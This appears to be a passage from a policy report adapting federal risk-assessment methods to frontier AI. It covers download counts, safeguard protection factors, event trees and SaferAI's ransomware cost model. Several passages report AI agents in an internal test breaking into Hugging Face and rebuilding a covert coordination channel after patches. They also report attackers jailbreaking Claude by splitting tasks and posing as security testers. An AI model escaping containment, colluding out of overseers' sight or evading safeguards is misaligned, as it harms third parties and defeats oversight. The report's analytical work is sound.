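Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it privately, so the developer has no log of what they ask it to do. The best public substitute for such a log is the download count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of those downloads.

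Hugging Face, which hosts the files, holds the underlying records and publishes download counts, but these are a poor measure of use. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests inflate the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. Lambert and Brand also found that about three quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the most capable open models. The total therefore greatly overstates exposure to models near the frontier.

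Open release differs from other exposures mainly because nobody can reverse it. When OSHA lowers the limit for benzene, workers breathe less of it afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Developers also can't make people install a safer version. An agency would therefore have to estimate exposure to a model over the whole time that people might use it, including uses that nobody had thought of at its release.

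Few people have access to models used only inside a company, but the safeguards may be off and the models may be newer than anything on sale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts exposure from internal-only use at about zero, allowing for a little insider misuse, hacking and theft. On July 21, 2026, the day after the date on the paper, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had broken into Hugging Face.

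The incident shows that an assessor can't reuse Anterola and colleagues' figure for loss of control. It does not refute the figure, which was an estimate of misuse by people. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to any risk from it. Developers hold the records of internal runs, and Anthropic's search of 141,006 evaluation runs shows that a company can count at least some of them.

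### Safeguards as exposure controls

Factories reduce exposure to benzene by enclosing equipment and ventilating rooms, and they give workers respirators where those measures are not enough. OSHA assigns a half-mask respirator a protection factor of 10, so someone wearing it properly should breathe no more than a tenth of the concentration in the room.

AI developers use identity checks, account monitoring, security around the model weights and filters that block dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes in an October update that Anthropic and OpenAI have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anterola and colleagues propose something close to a protection factor for cyber misuse. They set exposure through a public API, which lets any customer's software use the model, at 1 and estimate exposure through other forms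 of access relative to that.

| Form of access | Exposure from the least skilled attackers | Exposure from the most skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Public API | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 |

In respirator terms, the filters have a protection factor of about 2. Vetting has a factor of 1,000 against the least skilled attackers but only about 11 against the most skilled, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. By the paper's illustrative estimate, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would need a factor of about 68 to keep the extra cyber harm below $1 billion a year.

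These numbers are the researchers' own assumptions, which they call "uncited author priors." One row looks backwards, since it gives filters slightly more effect against skilled attackers, who should be better at getting around them. The paper's list of what an auditor would have to measure is more useful. It includes how often identity checks accept an impostor, how often people get past the filters, how often monitoring misses them, how often thieves take over a legitimate account and how well the developer protects the weights. Much of this data would have to come from the developers, although Anterola and colleagues say some is scattered among standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports.

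Even good measurements would go out of date, because users adapt. Unlike a worker wearing a respirator, a person blocked by a filter often wants to defeat the protection, and can reword the request, divide it into harmless-looking parts or open another account. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing defenses.

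Blocked users can also switch to a different model. AISI found that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so even a perfect filter on one product might only delay some attackers. Blocking 90% of dangerous requests to one model may therefore reduce total exposure by less than 90%, unlike ventilation that removes 90% of a vapor.

A safeguard that works on a model may fail in a product built around it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tests of AI systems for biological research in which the surrounding software, which plans tasks and operates other tools, made it possible to get help that the model alone would have restricted. Agents can also get around controls. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI found agents coordinating through shared infrastructure weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It patched the weaknesses they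 were using and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days.

### What misuse reports count

Developers also publish accounts of misuse they have caught, such as Anthropic's report of the attack on 30 organizations. These accounts are the most direct evidence that people with harmful intentions use the models. But they include only detected cases, so the total can rise because misuse has increased or because the company has become better at finding it.

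A company is also more likely to find the kinds of misuse it looks for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. The 2025 campaign could be one attempt, because one group planned it, or about 30, because the group chose about 30 targets. Thirty is the better number for an annual count of victims, but an estimate of how many hostile groups are using AI should count the campaign once. An agency that combined reports from several developers would have to make the developers count the same way, and would still have no reports from people running downloaded models on their own computers.

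### Many attempts with a small chance of success

As an invented example, suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year at some catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5%. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is therefore about 9.5%.

| Attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success in a year |
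|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 33% |

Doubling the chance that each attempt succeeds has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts, so an error in the exposure estimate matters as much as an error in the uplift estimate.

The calculation unrealistically gives every attempt the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one of the 1,000 people is skilled and has a 10% chance, while the other 999 have none. The average is still 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a catastrophe is still about 10%. Now suppose a safeguard blocks 990 of the attempts. The developer could truthfully report a 99% blocking rate in both cases, but the risk would fall to about 0.1% if everyone were equally capable and stay at 10% if the skilled person were among the ten who got through.

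Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures for cybercrime without AI are similarly uneven. They divide $500 billion of annual damage among about 103 million attempts, mostly phishing and common malware, for an average of just under $5,000 per attempt. Only 72 of those attempts are of kinds that would typically cause more than $1 billion in damage if they succeeded. The researchers chose the figures to add up to $500 billion, so the exact split is weak evidence of the real distribution. But if the real distribution is similar, an assessor could measure the other 103 million attempts perfectly and learn almost nothing about the risk of a catastrophe. A random sample of users would probably miss the few people who might cause one.

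### When attempts share a flaw

The 9.5% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so a trick that defeats its safeguards for one person may work for everyone who learns of it.

Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 the safeguards hold and every attempt fails. In the remaining year someone publishes a way around them, and each of the 1,000 attempts has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of successes is still one every ten years. But the chance of at least one success in a given year is now about 1%, and in a year when the safeguards fail, about ten attempts can be expected to succeed.

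Whether the shared flaw is better or worse than independent attempts depends on the harm. If a single success would start a pandemic, the shared flaw makes a pandemic less likely in any given year than independent attempts with the same average number of successes. If the attacks are on hospital networks, ten at once may overwhelm specialists who could have dealt with them one at a time.

A shared flaw also makes a good safety record less reassuring. With independent attempts, the probability of 20 years without a success is about 14%, so such a record would be some evidence that the estimate was too high. With the shared flaw, the probability is 82%, so the record would be very little evidence of what will happen when someone finds the flaw.

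Engineers often estimate the reliability of equipment from the failure rates of its parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this is insufficient for advanced AI, because the system itself can discover and exploit new ways to fail. Before the Hugging Face attack, an assessor who treated the agents' separate tests as independent trials would have badly misjudged the danger, because the agents were sharing what they found.

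A developer that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once. If the model is open, the flaw remains in every copy whose owner does not install the fix, and an attacker has no reason to install it.

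## Federal risk assessments that use no dose-response curve

Federal agencies have assessed the risk of reactor meltdowns, airplanes losing their controls and terrorist attacks, for which a dose-response curve makes little sense. They usually describe a sequence of events that could lead to harm and estimate how likely each step is. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues counted terms related to risk assessment in each agency's regulations. EPA ranked in the 99th percentile, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the office that licenses space launches were both in the 98th. Word counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that the toxicology approach is only one of several established federal methods.

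### Event trees

Engineers often lay out the possible courses of an accident as an event tree. The tree starts with an initiating event, such as a power failure, and forks wherever events could unfold in more than one way, with a probability for each branch. Washburn (2007), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, compares this to a walk that takes a random branch at every fork and ends at a consequence, such as a number of deaths. Assessors calculate how often a path occurs by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of every branch along the path.

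Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear plant loses outside power once every ten years. Its backup generator fails to start 1 time in 100. If the generator fails, the crew has an 80% chance of restoring power before the reactor overheats. If the crew is too late, the building around the reactor has a 90% chance of containing the radioactive material.

| After the plant loses outside power | Frequency per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
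|---|---|---|---|
| Generator starts | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
| Generator fails, crew restores power | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0008 | 0 | 0 |
| Generator and crew fail, building holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.00018 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Generator, crew and building all fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00002 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The total is about 0.02 deaths a year, nearly all from a path that occurs once in 50,000 years. An assessor can make this estimate without anyone having seen that accident, using only knowledge of power cuts, generators, crews and containment buildings. This makes the method attractive for catastrophes that have never happened. Scenario models of AI risk use the same arithmetic.

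Each probability has to account for what has already happened on the path, which is easy to get wrong. If floods cause many of the power cuts and also swamp generators, the generator might fail 1 time in 10 when the plant needs it, and expected deaths would be ten times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Assessors can also overlook a path, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

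### The 1975 reactor study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it had begun the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400. Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The study combined event trees with fault trees, which work backward from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

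The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the older agency's regulatory work, released the final report in October 1975. In its press release, the commission put the chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion per year. It also said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

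Representative Morris Udall and others doubted these figures, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review group led by Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. But it concluded that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty, partly because there was too little data on many failures and nobody could quantify common-cause failures. It also criticized some of the statistical methods. Lewis told the commission that the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, rather than a summary.

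In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the group's findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall reactor risk reliable, but it supported wider use of the method in regulation. According to a summary of a letter from that year, in a record released by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024), the commission accepted the criticism without withdrawing its support for the study.

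The commission still allowed its staff to use event trees to compare possible accidents or alternative designs. Staff could use them to estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or defend a cautious estimate. The commission also barred staff from making the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

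The ranking requires only the relative sizes of the risks, but a finding that a risk is large enough to regulate usually requires some idea of its absolute size. In the example above, a better generator might still be the best investment even if all the frequencies were wrong by a factor of ten.

The method became standard in nuclear regulation. The commission published case studies using it in 1991 and a tutorial in 1994. Both build on the 1975 study, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*.

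### Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any catastrophic failure of an airplane's systems to be "extremely improbable." FAA guidance defines that term as an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit applies separately to each type of catastrophic failure, so an airplane's overall chance of crashing can be higher.

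The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to Britain's certification of the Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated from rough accident statistics that airplanes had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that system failures caused about a tenth of these. They therefore wanted no more than one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airplane had at most 100 types of catastrophic system failure, a round number, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one per billion flight hours for each type. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982.

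No manufacturer could test an airplane long enough to demonstrate such a low rate. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. Suppose an airplane has two independent control units and can fly safely with either one. If each unit fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is one in 10 billion, which meets the limit.

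That result assumes that someone notices and repairs a broken unit before the next flight. If one unit can stay broken unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the chance of losing both during a single flight could rise to about one in 10 million towards the end of that period. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where they can and to limit how long the rest can persist.

Manufacturers support these calculations with ground, simulator and flight tests, and with the service records of similar equipment. The FAA acknowledges that component failure rates are usually imprecise, and will accept a calculated rate up to about three times the limit. It considers exhaustive testing of complex systems impossible or impractical, so manufacturers must also show that they developed these systems through a disciplined process that catches errors.

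Besides the probability calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It treats multiple failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough.

The calculation leaves out human error and sabotage, which both matter a great deal for AI. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on errors by pilots or maintenance workers, so manufacturers have to show that people can reasonably be expected to notice a problem and respond in time. The FAA's definition of outside events includes lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, so the method behind the one-in-a-billion limit does not estimate the likelihood of an attack.

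### Explosions and machinery

OSHA assesses sudden physical hazards more simply, mostly from accident counts and engineering judgment. In December 1977, five grain elevator explosions killed 59 people. Investigators knew without a dose-response study that grain dust had been the fuel, and engineers already understood how dust, air and a spark produce an explosion. They could judge how many past accidents better cleaning and maintenance would have prevented.

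OSHA's *Grain Handling* (1987) set minimum requirements for controlling fires and dust explosions in grain elevators and mills. Employers have to act when dust is 1/8 inch deep in priority areas of grain elevators, such as floors near grinding equipment. In *Grain Handling Facilities* (1994), OSHA decided not to extend this trigger to other areas. The assessment did not depend on a curve relating dust depth to deaths. The 1/8 inch depth is a practical trigger for cleaning, though it may look like a dose.

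OSHA could later check whether accidents had declined. OSHA (2003) credited the rule with reducing deaths from grain explosions by 70% and injuries by 55%. It estimated that the rule, which also covers suffocation in grain, had prevented an average of 9.4 deaths a year. Industry figures in the National Grain and Feed Association's *Dramatic Decline in Number and Severity of Explosions* (2025) show 94% fewer deaths from 2006 to 2016 than from 1976 to 1985, although facilities were handling more grain.

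The rule may not have caused the whole decline. The industry's baseline includes the disasters of 1977, so some improvement was likely even without the rule. Equipment may also have improved for other reasons. But the accidents were frequent enough, and their causes clear enough, for OSHA to see whether its judgment had been roughly right.

OSHA used similar reasoning for machines that start unexpectedly while someone is repairing them. Its 1989 lockout/tagout standard requires employers to cut off a machine's energy before servicing it and usually to lock the switch. OSHA estimates that compliance prevents about 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year. An estimate like this requires a count of accidents and a judgment about how many a locked switch would have prevented, but it doesn't require a dose-response curve.

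### The bioterrorism assessment

The closest federal precedent for assessing AI misuse is the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. A 2004 directive from President George W. Bush called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide biodefense spending. The department completed the first in 2006, covering 28 pathogens and toxins. The department used an event tree and cited the nuclear commission's work as the basis for its method.

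The tree had 17 stages. Twelve were choices by the attackers, such as how often to attack, what kind of target to attack and which agent to use. At the other five, the authorities might intercept the attackers or detect the attack. Because some probabilities depended on earlier choices, the experts had to supply thousands of probabilities. The National Academies found that most of these experts worked for Battelle, a research contractor. The department maintains that intelligence analysts supplied the judgments about terrorists' decisions.

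For each branch, the experts gave an expected probability and apparently also a range. Separate models estimated how many people each type of attack would kill. A computer then drew a value for every branch, calculated the resulting deaths, and repeated this 500 times for each agent. Once attackers had chosen an agent, a typical path had a probability of about one in 10 billion and might lead to tens of thousands of deaths. The department added up the paths for each agent, weighted the totals by how likely attackers were to choose that agent, and ranked the 28 agents.

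The department reported each agent's risk as a share of the total for all 28 and did not give the expected number of deaths, even in the classified report. If a new detection system had cut deaths from every agent by two thirds, none of the shares would have changed. The shares might help officials divide a fixed budget among vaccines, but they could not show whether bioterrorism was a large risk or a small one.

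### Why fixed probabilities fail against an adversary

The department had asked the National Research Council, which also produced the 1983 report, to review its method. In its 2008 report, the review committee objected most strongly to the treatment of attackers' choices. An event tree assigns a probability to a terrorist's decision just as it would to a valve failure, even though terrorists may see a new defense and choose a different attack. The committee concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input."

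Treating attack probabilities as fixed can overstate the benefit of a defense. Suppose attackers can choose attack A, which would kill 1,000 people, or attack B, which would kill 800. Experts put the probability of A at 60% and of B at 40%, so the expected toll of an attack is 920. The government then buys a treatment that reduces the toll of A to 100. With the probabilities fixed, the expected toll falls to 380, and the treatment appears to save 540 lives per attack. But if attackers always choose the deadliest option, they will switch from A to B, and the toll will fall only from 1,000 to 800, a saving of 200 lives.

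The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out three ways to model this behavior:

- A decision tree keeps the random events but replaces each probability for an attacker's choice with a calculation of which option would do the most damage.
- An optimization model adds the government's choices. The government picks defenses within a budget, the attackers respond to what they can see, and the government limits the damage with whatever it has bought.
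- A game-theoretic model also treats attackers' actions as results of the calculation, while allowing the consequences of each attack to vary at random.

The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. It thought this was a fairly cheap way to find what defenders had overlooked, but noted that red teaming alone is not enough to decide how to divide money among defenses.

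The committee also criticized the mathematics of the 2006 assessment, including a formula for how many attacks a group would complete before the authorities stopped it. If the group has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected number is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and its contractor's later correction gave 91. The committee thought the calculation was pointless anyway, because after one attack the country would change its defenses and all the probabilities would be out of date.

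The committee recommended removing this stage, along with the one for how often terrorists try to attack. It wanted the department to report actual probabilities and consequences instead of normalized results, and to use simpler disease models where data were scarce. It unanimously concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults.

### The department's response

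The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) disputed much of this. The department argued that its analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they assigned probabilities, and that terrorists would not know which choices cause the most deaths, since even the government's own models could not always predict this. A realistic decision model would need information about what the attackers believed, which nobody had.

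The objection to assuming perfectly informed attackers is sound. The committee called its optimization model very conservative, because it assumes the worst attack, which may not be the most likely one. But the department's argument does not justify the fixed probabilities. An analyst may understand terrorists very well and still give a probability that becomes wrong once the terrorists learn about a new defense. The department would have had to ask its analysts for new probabilities for each defense it was considering.

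The Department of Homeland Security also polled risk specialists, including Vicki Bier and Ralph Keeney. It reported that they considered event trees for terrorism reasonable at best and debatable at worst. The department organized the poll to defend its own work, so the poll is weak evidence that the 2006 assessment was sound, but it does suggest that specialists had not agreed to abandon event trees.

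The Department of Homeland Security conceded only one mathematical error, which it said had not affected the results. It corrected the error for its 2008 assessment, adopted some of the committee's earlier suggestions and planned work on models of attackers' decisions for fiscal 2009. It continued to report relative risk because White House and department officials had told the committee they wanted this. In its public comments after the final review, the department promised to adopt "credible, substantiated" recommendations in later assessments.

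Neither approach would give a regulator everything it needs to find a significant risk. The department hid the size of its result. The committee would have revealed the size but removed the department's estimate of how often terrorists would attack. Leaving out that estimate may be sensible when the government has already decided to spend money on defense and only needs to know where, but an agency that has to justify regulating at all would still need evidence about how likely an attack is. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a related criticism of the department's assessments, arguing that the important unknowns were what real adversaries wanted and could do.

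### Using these methods for AI

Each method can deal with some feature of frontier AI that a dose-response curve cannot, but each also had data that AI assessors lack.

| Method | Feature of AI it can handle | Data its users had | What AI assessors lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor event trees | Catastrophes that take several steps and have never happened | Failure records for some equipment | Stable parts with known failure rates |
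| Aviation safety analysis | Several safeguards that might share a flaw | Component data, tests and long service records | Long experience with similar designs |
| OSHA accident counts | Incidents that recur, such as agents breaking into systems | Years of recorded explosions, injuries and deaths | Consistent logs, and any record of the worst harms |
| Bioterrorism assessment | Attackers who choose between methods and targets | Intelligence on terrorists and research on diseases | A stable estimate of what attackers can do, since better models may change it |

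The hardest problem in building an event tree for an AI system is that the system has no parts with known failure rates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers do not assemble a model from components they designed and understand. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers together, and nobody can calculate from them how often the model will misbehave. An assessor can still draw a tree, but many of its probabilities will be expert opinions.

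Aviation's rule against single failures may be more useful for AI than its one-in-a-billion limit, because the rule can be applied without estimating a probability. Before the Hugging Face attack, a similar rule would have required OpenAI to assume that the barrier between its agents and the internet could fail, and to show that something else would prevent serious harm. A developer that used two copies of the same model to monitor an agent would have to show that they fail independently before counting them as two safeguards. Touzet and colleagues recommend combining firm requirements like these with probability estimates, as all five industries they compared do. However, they doubt that anyone can yet give strong guarantees about systems as opaque as current AI.

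The bioterrorism review is relevant to loss of control as well as misuse, because an AI agent may also look for a way around a new defense. AI assessors have one advantage over the Department of Homeland Security, which could not rerun a terrorist group's decisions with different defenses in place. A developer can run the same agent through the same simulation thousands of times, change one safeguard, and see how the agent's behavior changes. The results would be data on how an adversary adapts, provided the agent behaves in the simulation as it would outside.

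## Putting a number on frontier AI risk

Risk characterization, the last of the four steps, combines the results of the first three into an estimate of harm. For benzene, OSHA expressed that estimate in deaths per 1,000 workers. AI developers mostly publish capability scores, which Touzet and colleagues describe as inputs to a risk estimate rather than the estimate itself. A few researchers have also tried to estimate the risk, in dollars or deaths per year, and SaferAI's attempt is one of the most detailed.

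### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues set out the method in 2025:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. Cyberattacks alone gave 560 combinations, which SaferAI cut to nine by looking for ones that were plausible and mostly had precedents.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
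3. Estimate a baseline for attackers who get no real benefit from AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Pick indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Simulate the total. A computer draws a value for every parameter from the experts' ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

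In the last step, each run uses only one expert's ranges. An expert who is pessimistic about one parameter may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts within a run would let high guesses cancel low ones and make the total look more certain than it is.

The second step involves a compromise, because narrow questions are easier for experts to answer than broad ones, but a scenario with many narrow steps can leave out routes that real attackers would take. Two experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the same step, in which case their combined estimate describes neither attack.

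SaferAI tested whether its reviewers were paying attention by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but SaferAI tested only one person.

### From ransomware gangs to dollars

One of the nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a known software flaw that the company has not patched, steal data, and encrypt files. They then demand payment to unlock the files and threaten to publish what they stole.

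To estimate the number of gangs, SaferAI started with roughly 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger criminal organizations. It assumed that 200 of them have about ten members, that 40% of those 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of that last group get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which SaferAI rounded to ten. Other assumptions gave a range from 1 to 40.

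SaferAI had three estimates of how many attacks each gang attempts in a year: 150 based on the working time an attack takes, 350 based on records of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a gang together. It chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The estimate of 350 assumes that one attempt in ten succeeds, but the success rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate, the same records would imply about 550 attempts, which is above the range.

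The success rate comes from nine steps, all of which the gang must complete. SaferAI treats two other steps, finding a target and acquiring the tools, as certain to succeed.

| Step | Most likely chance of success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through the unpatched software | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the important files and servers | 85% | 70–95% |
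| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep a working connection to the network | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the nine most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. SaferAI assumed that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which averages $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs another $650,000. The baseline is therefore 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × about $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

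SaferAI checked this figure against outside data. Ransoms make up about $20 million of the total and go to roughly 100 criminals, or about $200,000 each. If all of the estimated 3,000 people in the business earned that much, they would collect about $600 million a year. The reported global total for ransoms in 2024 was $813 million. The check is not fully independent, because some of the model's inputs came from the same industry sources, but a model of an AI-assisted pandemic has no comparable figure to be checked against.

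The baseline is still very uncertain. Setting every input to its low value gives about $29,000 a year, and setting them all to their high values gives about $16 billion. Neither result is realistic, because every input would have to be extreme in the same direction. The simulation estimates how wide the range is when that rarely happens.

### The estimates with AI

SaferAI simulated the same scenario for attackers with unrestricted access to AI at two levels of capability.

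| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark performance as of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves everything in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely figure nearly doubles between the two levels, but the ranges overlap almost completely. For the 2025 models, the high end of the range is about 200 times the low end.

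The $102 million baseline and the $103 million in the first row are not comparable, so the small difference between them does not show that AI added almost nothing. The baseline is the product of the best guesses, while the figure in the table is the peak of a simulated distribution, whose average can be much higher because a few runs produce enormous losses. When SaferAI compared averages, it found that the 2025 models increased the damage in this scenario and in six of the other eight.

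SaferAI produced the ranges in the table by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists, because real specialists can need up to a month of part-time work to estimate one scenario. Nine human experts did estimate this scenario, and they predicted much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The five simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than the humans did, but that is weak evidence that they were right, since all five were the same model.

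In two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that 2025 AI reduced the damage. Their rationale was that unreliable tools might slow skilled attackers. But at least part of the apparent reduction comes from the method, because their ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect.

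SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and an agency would also have to deal with gaps in what they cover. The nine scenarios do not add up to total cyber risk. Experts estimate how AI would change both the number of attackers and their chance of success, but the model does not link the two, even though a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. Experts also estimate average damage, which makes rare disasters easy to miss. If one successful attack in 10,000 caused $10 billion in damage, it would add $1 million to the average damage per successful attack, more than doubling it. With about 128 successful attacks a year, such a disaster would happen roughly once in 78 years, so recent records would probably not include one.

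The risk of losing control of an AI is even harder to quantify. The third step has no natural equivalent for this risk, because it would require estimating how often an AI escapes human control in a world without AI.

### Broad bands and insurance scenarios

Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities are the wrong goal for events with little or no history. Their assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The likelihood of harm from misuse, for example, is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. The UK government's National Risk Register also uses bands to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

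Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability certainly exists, that the chance of serious misuse in a year is 1%, and that 5% of such misuse would cause a disaster. The chance of disaster that year is then 1 in 2,000, which falls in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Assessors who put the chance of misuse at 0.5% and 1.5% would choose the same band, so they would not need to argue over the difference. But if the chance of misuse and the chance of harm are each known only to within a tenfold range, the result could be anywhere in a hundredfold range, and bands make that uncertainty easier to see but do not reduce it.

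Bands are also least helpful near a legal threshold. If an agency has to show that a risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, a band that ends at 1 in 1,000 may accurately summarize the evidence but still leave the agency unable to act.

Someone has to think of a disaster before anyone can assign it a probability, so *Dark Speculation* (2025), by Carpenter, Ezell and two colleagues, proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the groups would then repeat the exercise.

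The proposal builds on a federal precedent. In 2024 the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate the losses on property, business interruption and workers' compensation if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium across part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The exercise supports only half of the proposal, because insurers had to estimate the attack's cost but not its probability.

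In the paper's simplest formula, expected yearly loss is the frequency of catastrophes multiplied by their average cost. An event expected once in 50 years that costs $50 billion contributes $1 billion a year. An analyst who relied only on past AI catastrophes of that kind would enter zero, because none has happened yet.

The main danger is that people find a detailed story convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Separating the underwriters from the writers should help. Carpenter and colleagues also expect detail to restrain exaggerated fears, since a writer who has to explain each step may find that one does not work. An underwriter would still have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar attacks, because the chance of a particular bomb on a particular corner is practically zero.

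### Company risk reports

Anthropic has published several reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed parts of them. The conclusions are verbal ratings. For example, in a 2025 pilot, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage human efforts in ways that lead to catastrophe as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

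Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) addresses sabotage with an argument based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and pre-release tests that found no dangerous and coherent goals of the model's own. This resembles what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Touzet and colleagues consider safety cases useful but no substitute for a risk model, because they are not meant to estimate how likely a harm is or how large it would be.

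METR saw unredacted material, so its reviews are a better check than outsiders could make from the public versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence in that report generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It was more critical of the February report's section on automated research and development, which rates the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating this work as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

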